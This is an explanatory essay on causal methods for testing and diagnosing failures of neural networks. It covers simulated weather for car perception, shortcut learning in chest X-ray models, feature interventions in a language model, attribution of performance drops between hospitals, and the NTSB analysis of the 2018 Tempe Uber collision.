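Engineers who change only one condition at a time from a clear day will never see fog at night. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore tested combinations. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they used the driving simulator CARLA to make a car approach a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. They gave cloud, rain, fog and the height and direction of the sun three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign:

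3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios

Varying the five weather and light conditions one at a time would have taken only 11 settings instead of 243. Those 11 would have been enough if the conditions' effects added up, but the five detectors disagreed most when dense fog and a low sun occurred together.

For each scenario, Vassilev and colleagues averaged the five detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. They required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. On a clear day with nothing blocking the sign, the average reached 0.75 in good time. With an ambulance partly in front of the sign, it reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres, which is too late for a comfortable stop.

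In another run with the same ambulance, heavy rain fell from a partly cloudy sky and the average reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this failure to the combination of rain and obstruction. The run without rain suggests that the ambulance was the main cause, because the sun was equally high in both runs and the bad weather delayed the car's reaching 0.75 by only about two more metres, or 0.15 seconds at that speed. A remedy for rain would therefore have helped this car little. Such comparisons are possible because the full set of combinations contains a dry counterpart for every wet scenario.

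The number of runs matters, as does the number of conditions. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes simulated crossings in which the experimenters changed the weather or the pedestrian's size or clothing and kept other conditions fixed. They varied the clothing over 15 runs with an adult, and the car braked late at least once for someone in bright clothes. One late stop could easily be chance. Even 15 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

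### Rendered rain and real rain

A simulator changes exactly what it is programmed to change, but its rain may not look like real rain. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compares heavy rain in CARLA 0.9.14, a simulator release from 2022, with a real photograph. The real streaks are thin and light grey, but the simulator drew thick, dark grey rectangles, and the researchers had to rebuild the effect. A detector might miss people behind these rectangles but cope well with real rain. It might also do better in simulated rain than on a real motorway, where lorries throw up spray.

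Engineers can instead start from real photographs and have generative AI add the rain. The streets are then real, but the AI may change more than the engineers asked for. Changing the colour of an object, for example, can also change details around it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. They confine each edit to a marked region and filter out poor results. In an example from *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), an edit to the weather also changed the positions and colours of vehicles. If a detector then misses a car, the cause may be one of those other changes rather than the weather.

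In *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited driving image. They checked that the requested change was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint were unchanged, and that the picture looked real. People are good at noticing a car that has moved, but they may not notice a faint texture that the editing software leaves across the whole picture, and a neural network could still react to it. Engineers can check for this by having the software redraw a dry scene as a dry scene. Any change in the detector's output then comes from the editing itself.

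None of these precautions replaces a test on real images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) include such a test in *AegisBench*, a preprint about drones that search for missing people. They first tested three detectors on two collections of daylight images altered to simulate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light. When they cut the light to 4.5% of its original level, none of the detectors found anybody in either collection. On 300 real drone images taken at night, the detectors did almost as badly, finding 2 of 759 people.

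The real images confirm that these detectors are useless at night, but they are weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe their darkest setting as dim dusk, so real night is probably darker. And when both results are close to zero, a difference between simulated and real darkness would not show up in them.

Their simulated smoke and dust also bear on the idea that detectors miss people in fog because fog lowers the picture's contrast. At the highest severity, smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same level. Yet on one collection of images, the same detector found 39% of people in one condition and only 6% in the other. Lost contrast therefore cannot be the whole explanation in this experiment. The simulated dust is also brown and grainy, and separate tests of colour and grain could show which of them matters.

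### The letter on the X-ray

Editing an image can also reveal that a network depends on something that should be irrelevant. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). A shortcut, in this literature, is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

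The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The images of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the images of people without the disease came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks scored highly on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original ones. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive image eliminated the drop in performance.

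Because a drop in performance between hospitals can have many causes, DeGrave and colleagues looked for specific cues the model might be using. Heat maps highlighted the image edges, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side. They also trained a generative network to make healthy patients' images look like those of COVID-19 patients, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it often altered the markers and edges too.

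They then changed these features by hand and recorded the effect on the odds, the predicted probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence:

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Put a marker from a healthy patient's image into a COVID-19 image | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Put a marker from a COVID-19 image into a healthy patient's image | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million |
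| Moved a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

Pasting anything into an image leaves edges that may disturb a network, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the odds as much as the first marker. For each of the other two edits, only 4 of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The networks had evidently learned that COVID-19 images used a different style of letter and showed the shoulders higher up.

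These figures come from individual images. They show how strongly the output can depend on a marker, but not how many diagnoses a marker determined. DeGrave and colleagues conclude, mainly from the loss of performance in other hospitals, that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They add that some shortcuts also work elsewhere. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from radiographs in both collections, which would improve its performance wherever the disease is more common in one sex. A good result in a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a network bases its diagnoses on the lungs.

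Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers built and examined hundreds of networks, which also guards against drawing conclusions from one unusual network.

Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to tell COVID-19 images from others by sharpness or contrast alone. The networks could do this on COVIDx, an early public collection, but not on three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This shows where a shortcut is available, but finding out whether a particular diagnostic network uses it still requires editing the images.

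### Changing what the network learns from

Shortcuts have persisted since the pandemic. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, so in training data a drain is a strong sign of a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network was therefore worse at recognising untreated patients, who needed the diagnosis most.

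This comparison shows only an association, because untreated lungs may have collapsed less, making the collapse harder to recognise. Erasing the drain from an image would separate this explanation from reliance on the drain. Software for editing radiographs now exists. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that modifies real chest radiographs while preserving the patient's anatomy, and finds signs that leading diagnostic networks may use shortcuts.

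If erasing the drain changes the output, the network depends on the drain. The edit does not show how the network came to depend on it or whether different training data would have prevented this, so engineers have to change the data and retrain the network to find out.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as do 100 of 1,000 patients without one. To make the drain uninformative, the engineers keep 100 images of each kind, which leaves 400 of the original 2,000:

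| | Original data | Balanced data | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 900 | 100 | 180 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| No collapse, drain | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| No collapse, no drain | 900 | 100 | 180 |

A network trained on the balanced data may do worse than the original because it learned from a fifth of the images. The engineers should therefore compare it with a network trained on 400 images in the old proportions, as in the last column. Because training involves chance, they should train several networks of each kind, then erase the drains from the same set of test images. If the outputs change much more in the comparison networks than in the balanced ones, the correlation in the training data caused the dependence on drains, which image editing alone cannot establish. The balanced networks also show how well a network can recognise a collapsed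 lung without the shortcut.

Balancing requires at least a few images for each combination of disease status and source. The first data set of DeGrave and colleagues had no disease-free images from the COVID-19 sources, so no selection of images could have separated the disease from its source. Blacking out the letters in every image would have removed one shortcut but left another, the position of the shoulders.

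*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares balancing with techniques that change how a network represents images. In one comparison, balancing alone raised the AUROC by 38% relative to ordinary training. The benefit was smaller for chest radiographs in which fluid around the lungs was correlated with the patient's sex, apparently because the networks already depended less on sex. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but the size of the problem varies by task.

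*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that starting with a large network already trained on many other images does not remove the problem either. The paper instead adjusts the predicted probabilities separately for patients with and without drains, and reports that this beat all the alternatives it tested. The drawback for a safety case is that somebody has to know about the drain beforehand.

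Engineers can run training experiments on driving data too. *FogDrive* (2026) contains about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. Mixing the densities during training improved 3D object detection without adding data, so extra images cannot explain the improvement, as they might have in the umbrella example. However, the training and test images contain the same simulated fog, so the networks may have learned to see through only the fog that the simulation's formula produces.

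The drone experiment shows that this worry is justified. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on mildly darkened images and tested them on the darkest setting, which the training had left out. Recall there rose from zero to between 6% and 19%, though performance in other conditions got somewhat worse, depending on the type of detector. A lack of dark images had therefore contributed to the failure in simulated darkness. But the extra training did not help on real night images, which show the conditions the drones would actually fly in.

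Engineers also have to repeat an input experiment whenever a supplier retrains the detector. This takes little work because the 2,000 paired images already exist. Vinaykumar and Kamasani made such a check and found the total failure in low light again in networks from three separate training runs.

### Heat maps and internal switches

A neural network turns a picture into an output by calculating millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers who want to know how an error arises inside the network often begin with a heat map. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method that gradually blends an image with others from the training data and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way.

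The resulting map highlights a region but doesn't show which of its features matter. A bright patch over the shoulder could reflect the shoulder's height in the picture, its brightness or the edge of a bone. DeGrave and colleagues established, by moving the shoulders, that their height mattered. Even a reassuring map that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the network is responding to signs of disease or to something else in the same area. The map is best used to form suspicions about what the network relies on, and it leaves out the steps between the pixels and the diagnosis.

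To study those steps, researchers can set some activations to new values while the network runs, let the rest of the calculation continue, and see whether the output changes. This is again do(X = x), with X inside the network. They have better access to X here than on a street, since they can read and change every number. But a single activation usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so changing it has no clear meaning.

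Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this difficulty in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second model to reproduce much of Haiku's internal calculation using 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They can then draw a graph of the features that led to the answer to a given question. Because the second model is an imperfect copy, they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku.

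In one case, Lindsey and colleagues studied wrong answers about unfamiliar names. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The graphs suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and that features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with a word such as "Underspecified".

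The same mechanism could explain an error that occurred without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. The name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not supply a correct title.

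Some interventions did not work as expected. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts, compared with their normal activity, to produce interesting effects. Such changes may put a network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, much as the simulator's thick grey rectangles give a detector unrealistic images of rain. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The way they carry out the interventions also guarantees some agreement with their graphs, so they give most weight to the effect on the final answer. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used a related technique to find features for known and unknown names, and showed that these affect whether a model treats a question as answerable, which gives the account some support.

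Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the cases they published are successes. A manufacturer could not report only the successes. If a similar method explained 25 of a detector's 100 known misses, the other 75 might have different causes, because the errors that are easiest to explain are not a random sample.

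Researchers have begun to look for such features in networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes changing one thing in the front-camera image, keeping the car's past movement and intended direction fixed, and running the network again. This can show whether a feature labelled "pedestrian" responds when a pedestrian appears. However, the feature could respond every time and still have no influence on braking. Engineers can find out whether it does only by changing the feature itself.

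## Field data: finding what caused a drop in performance

Conditions also change without anybody designing an experiment. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to find lung nodules (small growths that are sometimes cancer) in CT scans, and the network misses 4% of them. A second hospital installs the same network, and it misses 9%. With 1,000 nodules at each hospital, chance would almost never produce so large a difference. The network is the same, so the cause must be something that differs between the hospitals, and several things probably do.

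### Patients, scanners and labels

Three kinds of difference could account for the extra misses:

| Difference | At the second hospital | For a pedestrian detector in a new city | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More nodules are small, and the network finds those harder | More people cross in the dark | Train on more of the hard cases |
| Appearance of images | The scanner smooths its pictures, so small nodules fade | A different camera produces grainier pictures | Adjust the equipment or train on its images |
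| Labelling practice | Radiologists also mark tiny spots that the first hospital ignores | Annotators also draw boxes around half-hidden people | Label both sets of images by the same rule |

A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another. Some methods correct automatically for a new scanner, but according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), they fail when the frequency of the disease has changed. If the labelling caused the drop, the network may be finding the same nodules as before, while the second hospital counts more spots as misses. The network then needs retraining only if the tiny spots matter medically, in which case the first hospital's 4% was too optimistic.

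The explanations can also be hard to tell apart. If the second hospital's labels contain twice the proportion of small nodules, its patients may have more of them, or its radiologists may mark spots that others would ignore. More scans from the second hospital would not settle this. Asking its radiologists to label a few hundred scans from the first hospital would help, because the patients and scanner stay the same and only the labelling changes.

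Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe the same three categories for medical images and call them prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities. They treat a network's unequal performance across patient groups as a problem of moving it from biased data to an unbiased setting. If unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in one racial group, developers can collect more data or rebalance what they have. If some regions refer patients for ultrasound later than others, the disease looks different in the images, and Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists apart from better data. If a language model extracts diagnoses from English reports more accurately than from Spanish ones, developers may have to relabel the images. Until they do, test results are also hard to interpret because the test labels are unreliable.

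Some differences between groups should stay. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a network that detects signs of age in a brain scan is using relevant information, and forcing it to ignore age would make it worse. In the data, this effect of age looks like the distortion in the skin clinics. Jones and colleagues conclude that observational data alone cannot distinguish the two, so someone has to know why the groups differ.

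To decide which way the arrow between image and label should point in a causal graph, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the label. A laboratory result from a biopsy would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image. A diagnosis taken from a radiologist's report is less clear, since the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. The 2019 preprint adds the patient's actual anatomy to the graph as an unobserved variable. This separates a change in patients' bodies from a change in the scanner, which may look alike in the images.

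### Replacing one mechanism at a time

With the arrows in place, the three kinds of difference correspond to three parts of a formula. If the case determines the image and a radiologist labels what the image shows, the probability of any combination is

P(case, image, label) = P(case) × P(image | case) × P(label | image)

Each factor is a mechanism that describes how one quantity arises from its direct causes. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the others, as when a hospital buys a new scanner but serves the same patients. They replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and measure how each replacement changes the quantity of interest. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) notes that if a quantity changes while its direct causes remain stable, its own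 mechanism must have changed.

For the nodules, suppose that both hospitals label in the same way, so that only the case mix and the scanner differ:

| Case mix | Scanner | Small nodules | Large ones missed | Small ones missed | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20% | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| New | Old | 40% | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| Old | New | 20% | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| New | New | 40% | 1% | 21% | 9% |

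Only the top and bottom rows describe real hospitals. The engineers calculate the middle rows by combining one hospital's case mix with the other's miss rates, much as Herd and colleagues recalculate an overall rate from separate situations. The new case mix alone adds 2 percentage points to the overall miss rate and the new scanner alone adds 1, but together they add 5. The other 2 points appear because the new scanner is especially bad for small nodules and the second hospital has more of them.

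How much each change contributes therefore depends on the order:

- If the case mix changes first, the error goes from 4% to 6% and then to 9%. The case mix adds 2 points and the scanner 3.
- If the scanner changes first, the error goes from 4% to 5% and then to 9%. The scanner adds 1 point and the case mix 4.

Budhathoki and colleagues remove this dependence with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. A mechanism's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of replacement. For n mechanisms,

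share of mechanism i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of (error just after replacing i − error just before)

In the example, the case mix gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points and the scanner gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points. The shares always add up to the total change, here 5 points, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. A share can be negative if a change reduced the error. Splitting the 2 extra points equally is a convention about fairness, since both changes were needed to produce them and neither hospital's records provide a basis for assigning them to one or the other.

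### Records from intensive care

A small change in the data can affect a network's errors much more than a large one, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide up the change in a model's performance instead of the change in the data. Data seldom fall into groups as simple as small and large nodules, so they give individual records different weights. In the nodule example, each small nodule from the first hospital would count twice (40% / 20%) and each large one three-quarters (60% / 80%), which raises the error rate from 4% to 6%. For more complicated records, they train a classifier to distinguish old data from new. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a record a two-thirds probability of being new, such records are about twice as common in the new data, and the record gets a weight of 2.

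They applied the method to a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Before training, they removed many of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create one known difference between the two groups. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival). The score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

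The method found the difference that Zhang and colleagues had planted. It is less clear that 29.5% was the right share, because nobody knows how much the other differences between the regions contributed. They then trained a new model with a larger number of older Midwestern patients. The score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions together or on the few Southern records alone. The improvement in the South is the more useful figure, because the gap can also shrink when the score in the Midwest gets worse.

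Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial faces, where they knew exactly what had changed. They generated pictures with nine attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, altered the mechanisms that produced between one and six of these, and used the method to explain the loss of accuracy in a network that predicted gender. They then selected the mechanisms with the largest shares of the loss, choosing as many as they had altered. With one altered mechanism the choice was always right, with two the average score was 72%, and with three to six it was between 85% and 93%. Choosing six of nine at random would score 67% on average, so the scores for many changes are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the mistakes to alterations that did not affect the network's accuracy.

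They also examined the task of recognising tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. They attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between image and label. This fits earlier findings that adapting a network to new images, without new labels, helps on these slides. The attribution does not show how the images differ, whereas DeGrave and colleagues could identify the letters and shoulders in their radiographs because they had edited the radiographs.

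Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, set scanners against labelling directly. Their networks outlined the damage that multiple sclerosis causes in the brain, using scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. They measured how well the network's outline overlapped with the annotator's:

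| What they meant to change | Loss attributed to labelling | Loss attributed to images |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the intended change received the larger average share. But the spread is larger than the average in every cell, so a hospital that relied on the result for one pair of annotators or centres could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The images also received a share when only the annotator changed, although they should have received none. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have labelled different patients or changed their habits over time, and they propose testing the method next on synthetic data with known answers.

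### A number that two hospitals counted differently

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for a cause without a detailed causal graph. They first test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerable amount in any sizeable group of patients. If it has, they test for each variable whether a change in that variable alone could explain the fall. They keep every variable that the data do not rule out, so a small data set may leave many possible causes. A human expert then has to find the real cause among them.

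Singh and colleagues trained one of their models to predict unplanned readmissions at an academic hospital, then moved it to a safety-net hospital, which treats many people who have little access to care elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up about two-fifths of the new patients. The main suspected cause was the recorded number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a significant fall in accuracy in any group due to changes in the patients' recorded data.

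This evidence is stronger than a calculated share of the drop because the researchers also inspected the suspected cause and then removed it. Although the drop was no longer statistically significant afterwards, a smaller one may remain, and so could a change in how the recorded data relate to readmission. The example also shows that the right remedy can be hard to guess. Many developers would have retrained the model, which would have left the two hospitals counting differently.

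### What the calculation needs

The shares that Zhang and colleagues calculate depend on a correct graph. In one of their examples, the same rise in a model's error is due entirely to a shift in the input if the input causes the label, but entirely to a shift in the label if the label causes the input. They also ran a test with pictures of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. When they weakened that link, they were able to identify it as the cause of the drop in performance by using the correct graph. When they considered each quantity separately, they attributed none of the drop to colour, because the overall proportion of each colour had not changed.

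Newer methods depend less on a correct causal graph, but they have not removed the need for one in general. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes replacing mechanisms as starting from a correctly assumed graph. *ShapShift* (2026) describes an alternative by Feng and colleagues that only requires dividing the variables into two sets, which is easier to defend but gives a coarser answer.

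Like the adjustment formula, the method works only if the engineers have recorded every relevant variable. If small nodules at the second hospital more often lay behind ribs, but the engineers had recorded only size, they might wrongly blame the scanner. Scanning the same patients, or a plastic model of a chest, on both machines would expose the mistake.

The old and new data must overlap as well. If the first hospital had never seen a small nodule, no weighting of its records could show how the network would do on small nodules with the old scanner. Overlap is harder to get with images, because a new scanner may leave a faint pattern in every image. The classifier can then tell old images from new ones perfectly, and no weighting of the old images can make them represent the new ones.

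Finally, the engineers need correct labels from both sites. Without labels from the second hospital, they might notice that its pictures look different but could not tell whether the network misses more nodules in them. Labels that depend on biopsies may take months to obtain.

Estimating these shares also takes many records. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they could calculate one mechanism's exact share, 0.169. With 1,000 records, the typical error of their estimate was about 0.18, larger than the share itself. With 50,000, it was about 0.04. The simulation differs from the intensive-care example, but it is a reason to treat the 29.5% figure, which is based on 250 Southern patients, as rough.

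### Shares and repairs

Even exact shares do not predict how much a repair will reduce the error. In the nodule example, the new scanner's share is 2 points, but if the second hospital replaced it with the old type, the error would fall by 3 points, from 9% to 6%. Restoring the old case mix would reduce the error by 4 points, although the share for the change in case mix is 3. These reductions add up to 7 points, more than the total increase of 5, because either repair alone removes the extra misses that the two changes cause together.

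Most repairs also do something other than reverse a change. A hospital cannot turn away patients because their nodules are small. It can retrain the network on more small nodules, but that changes its miss rates rather than the case mix. If retraining on the new scanner's pictures cut the miss rate for small nodules from 21% to 10%, the overall error would fall by 4.4 points to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, even though the repair was aimed at a 2-point share of the drop.

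Retraining can also do harm. In another example, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730 but made it worse for some people. An update limited to the affected group and the suspected variables reached 0.748, though the uncertainty ranges of the two updates overlap.

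A manufacturer can therefore use the shares to decide which repair to try first, but the error rate it claims afterwards has to come from testing the repaired system at the new site.

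## Failure investigations: explaining a particular event

A hospital can compare thousands of scans to find out why its network misses more nodules than before, but investigators of a fatal collision have only one event to study. They ask a counterfactual question about what would have prevented that collision.

An investigation starts from a known result and works back to its causes, as in Burton's backward analysis, whereas in a test engineers choose the conditions and don't know the result in advance. Investigators can use logs, which record what the system detected and did, and design documents, which describe what it was meant to do. They can also replay the event by rerunning the software on the recorded data. To learn how the car and the pedestrian would have moved after a different decision, they need a simulation or a track test.

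Pearl breaks such a counterfactual calculation into three steps. For the woman with the umbrella, investigators would first use the evidence to work out the circumstances of that evening. They would then change one thing in their model, perhaps by closing the umbrella, and finally run the model forward. Logs help greatly with the first step. The result of the last step depends on how well the model represents the software, the brakes and the people involved.

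### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed her bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An automated test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber approached at about 44 mph and struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

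The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her from then on. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
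| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between these two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The classification mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. The software usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and combined this assumption with the object's earlier positions. It assumed that an object classified as "other" was stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated the object as new.

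Someone who walks at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres in half a second. Software that keeps both positions can project the person's path into the car's lane, but if it has just discarded the first, the remaining position could equally well be that of a parked car. In Tempe the predictions therefore alternated between an object standing still and one travelling along the next lane, and until 1.5 seconds before the impact neither prediction put the object in the car's path.

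At that moment the software planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. Uber's emergency rules then applied, as they did in any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software held back the brakes for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still avoid the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

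### Wrong classes and deliberate rules

Only part of this sequence was a learned component's error. The NTSB does not identify which parts of Uber's software came from training, but the classifier most likely did, and it produced a changing series of wrong classes. Uber's developers had decided to discard old positions and to delay braking. They had also not given the software a way to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

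A test that only counted missed objects would have scored this encounter as a success, because the car detected something on the road in good time. A classification test would have recorded an error, but much of the harm from that error came through the rule about old positions. Burton's post-processing stage is supposed to compensate for such errors, but here it made the consequences worse.

The braking rules show how hard it can be to single out one cause. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began, and was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. A rough calculation gives the effect of removing the rules one after another:

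- Without the one-second delay, the software would have concluded at once that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It would have sounded the alert a second earlier and slowed gradually.
- If it had also been allowed to brake just to soften the impact, the limit on how fast braking could build up would still have applied. The car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.
- Without the limits as well, the car could have braked at the 0.92 g that police measured for that road. It would have needed 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres and stopped just short of her, provided the brakes reached full force immediately.

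None of these changes alone would have prevented the collision. An investigator who tried them one at a time might conclude that the braking rules made no difference, although together the rules probably did.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact.

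Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, although people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. Each car had carried two people until the previous autumn, when the company gave both jobs to one person. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator, and the company had no safety division. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures to counter their inattention as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of automated-vehicle testing.

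An attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision, and so would different software. Counterfactual reasoning therefore treats the operator's inattention and the software equally as causes. Calling one the probable cause and the other a contributing factor requires a further judgement, for example about whose task it was to act.

The investigation also found that Uber had known about the hazard. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they encountered them routinely. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. This was not a case of ontological uncertainty, because the operators already knew about such pedestrians even though the path-prediction software did not account for them.

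### Which counterfactuals anyone tried

The NTSB makes several claims about what would have prevented the crash, and they have very different support:

| What might have been different | How anyone checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement | No collision in 17, impact below 10 mph in 3 |
| The same | Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle | No collision, or a much slower one |
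| Uber's software of September 2018 | Uber simulated the crash | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, no collision |
| An attentive operator | Visibility observations and braking tests, then inference | 2 to 4 seconds to react, so a crash "likely" avoided or less severe |
| A second operator or closer supervision | Inference only | Lower risk |

The test car was a Volvo, and Uber had switched off its factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber did this because its own system's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and because the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham's test is valuable because it used real sensors and brakes and was independent of both companies.

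Uber's simulation is harder to interpret. By then the company had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere and to brake without the delay. The simulation supports the claim that the new version would have avoided this crash, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Uber's developers also knew which crash the new version had to avoid, so its success there is weak evidence about how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

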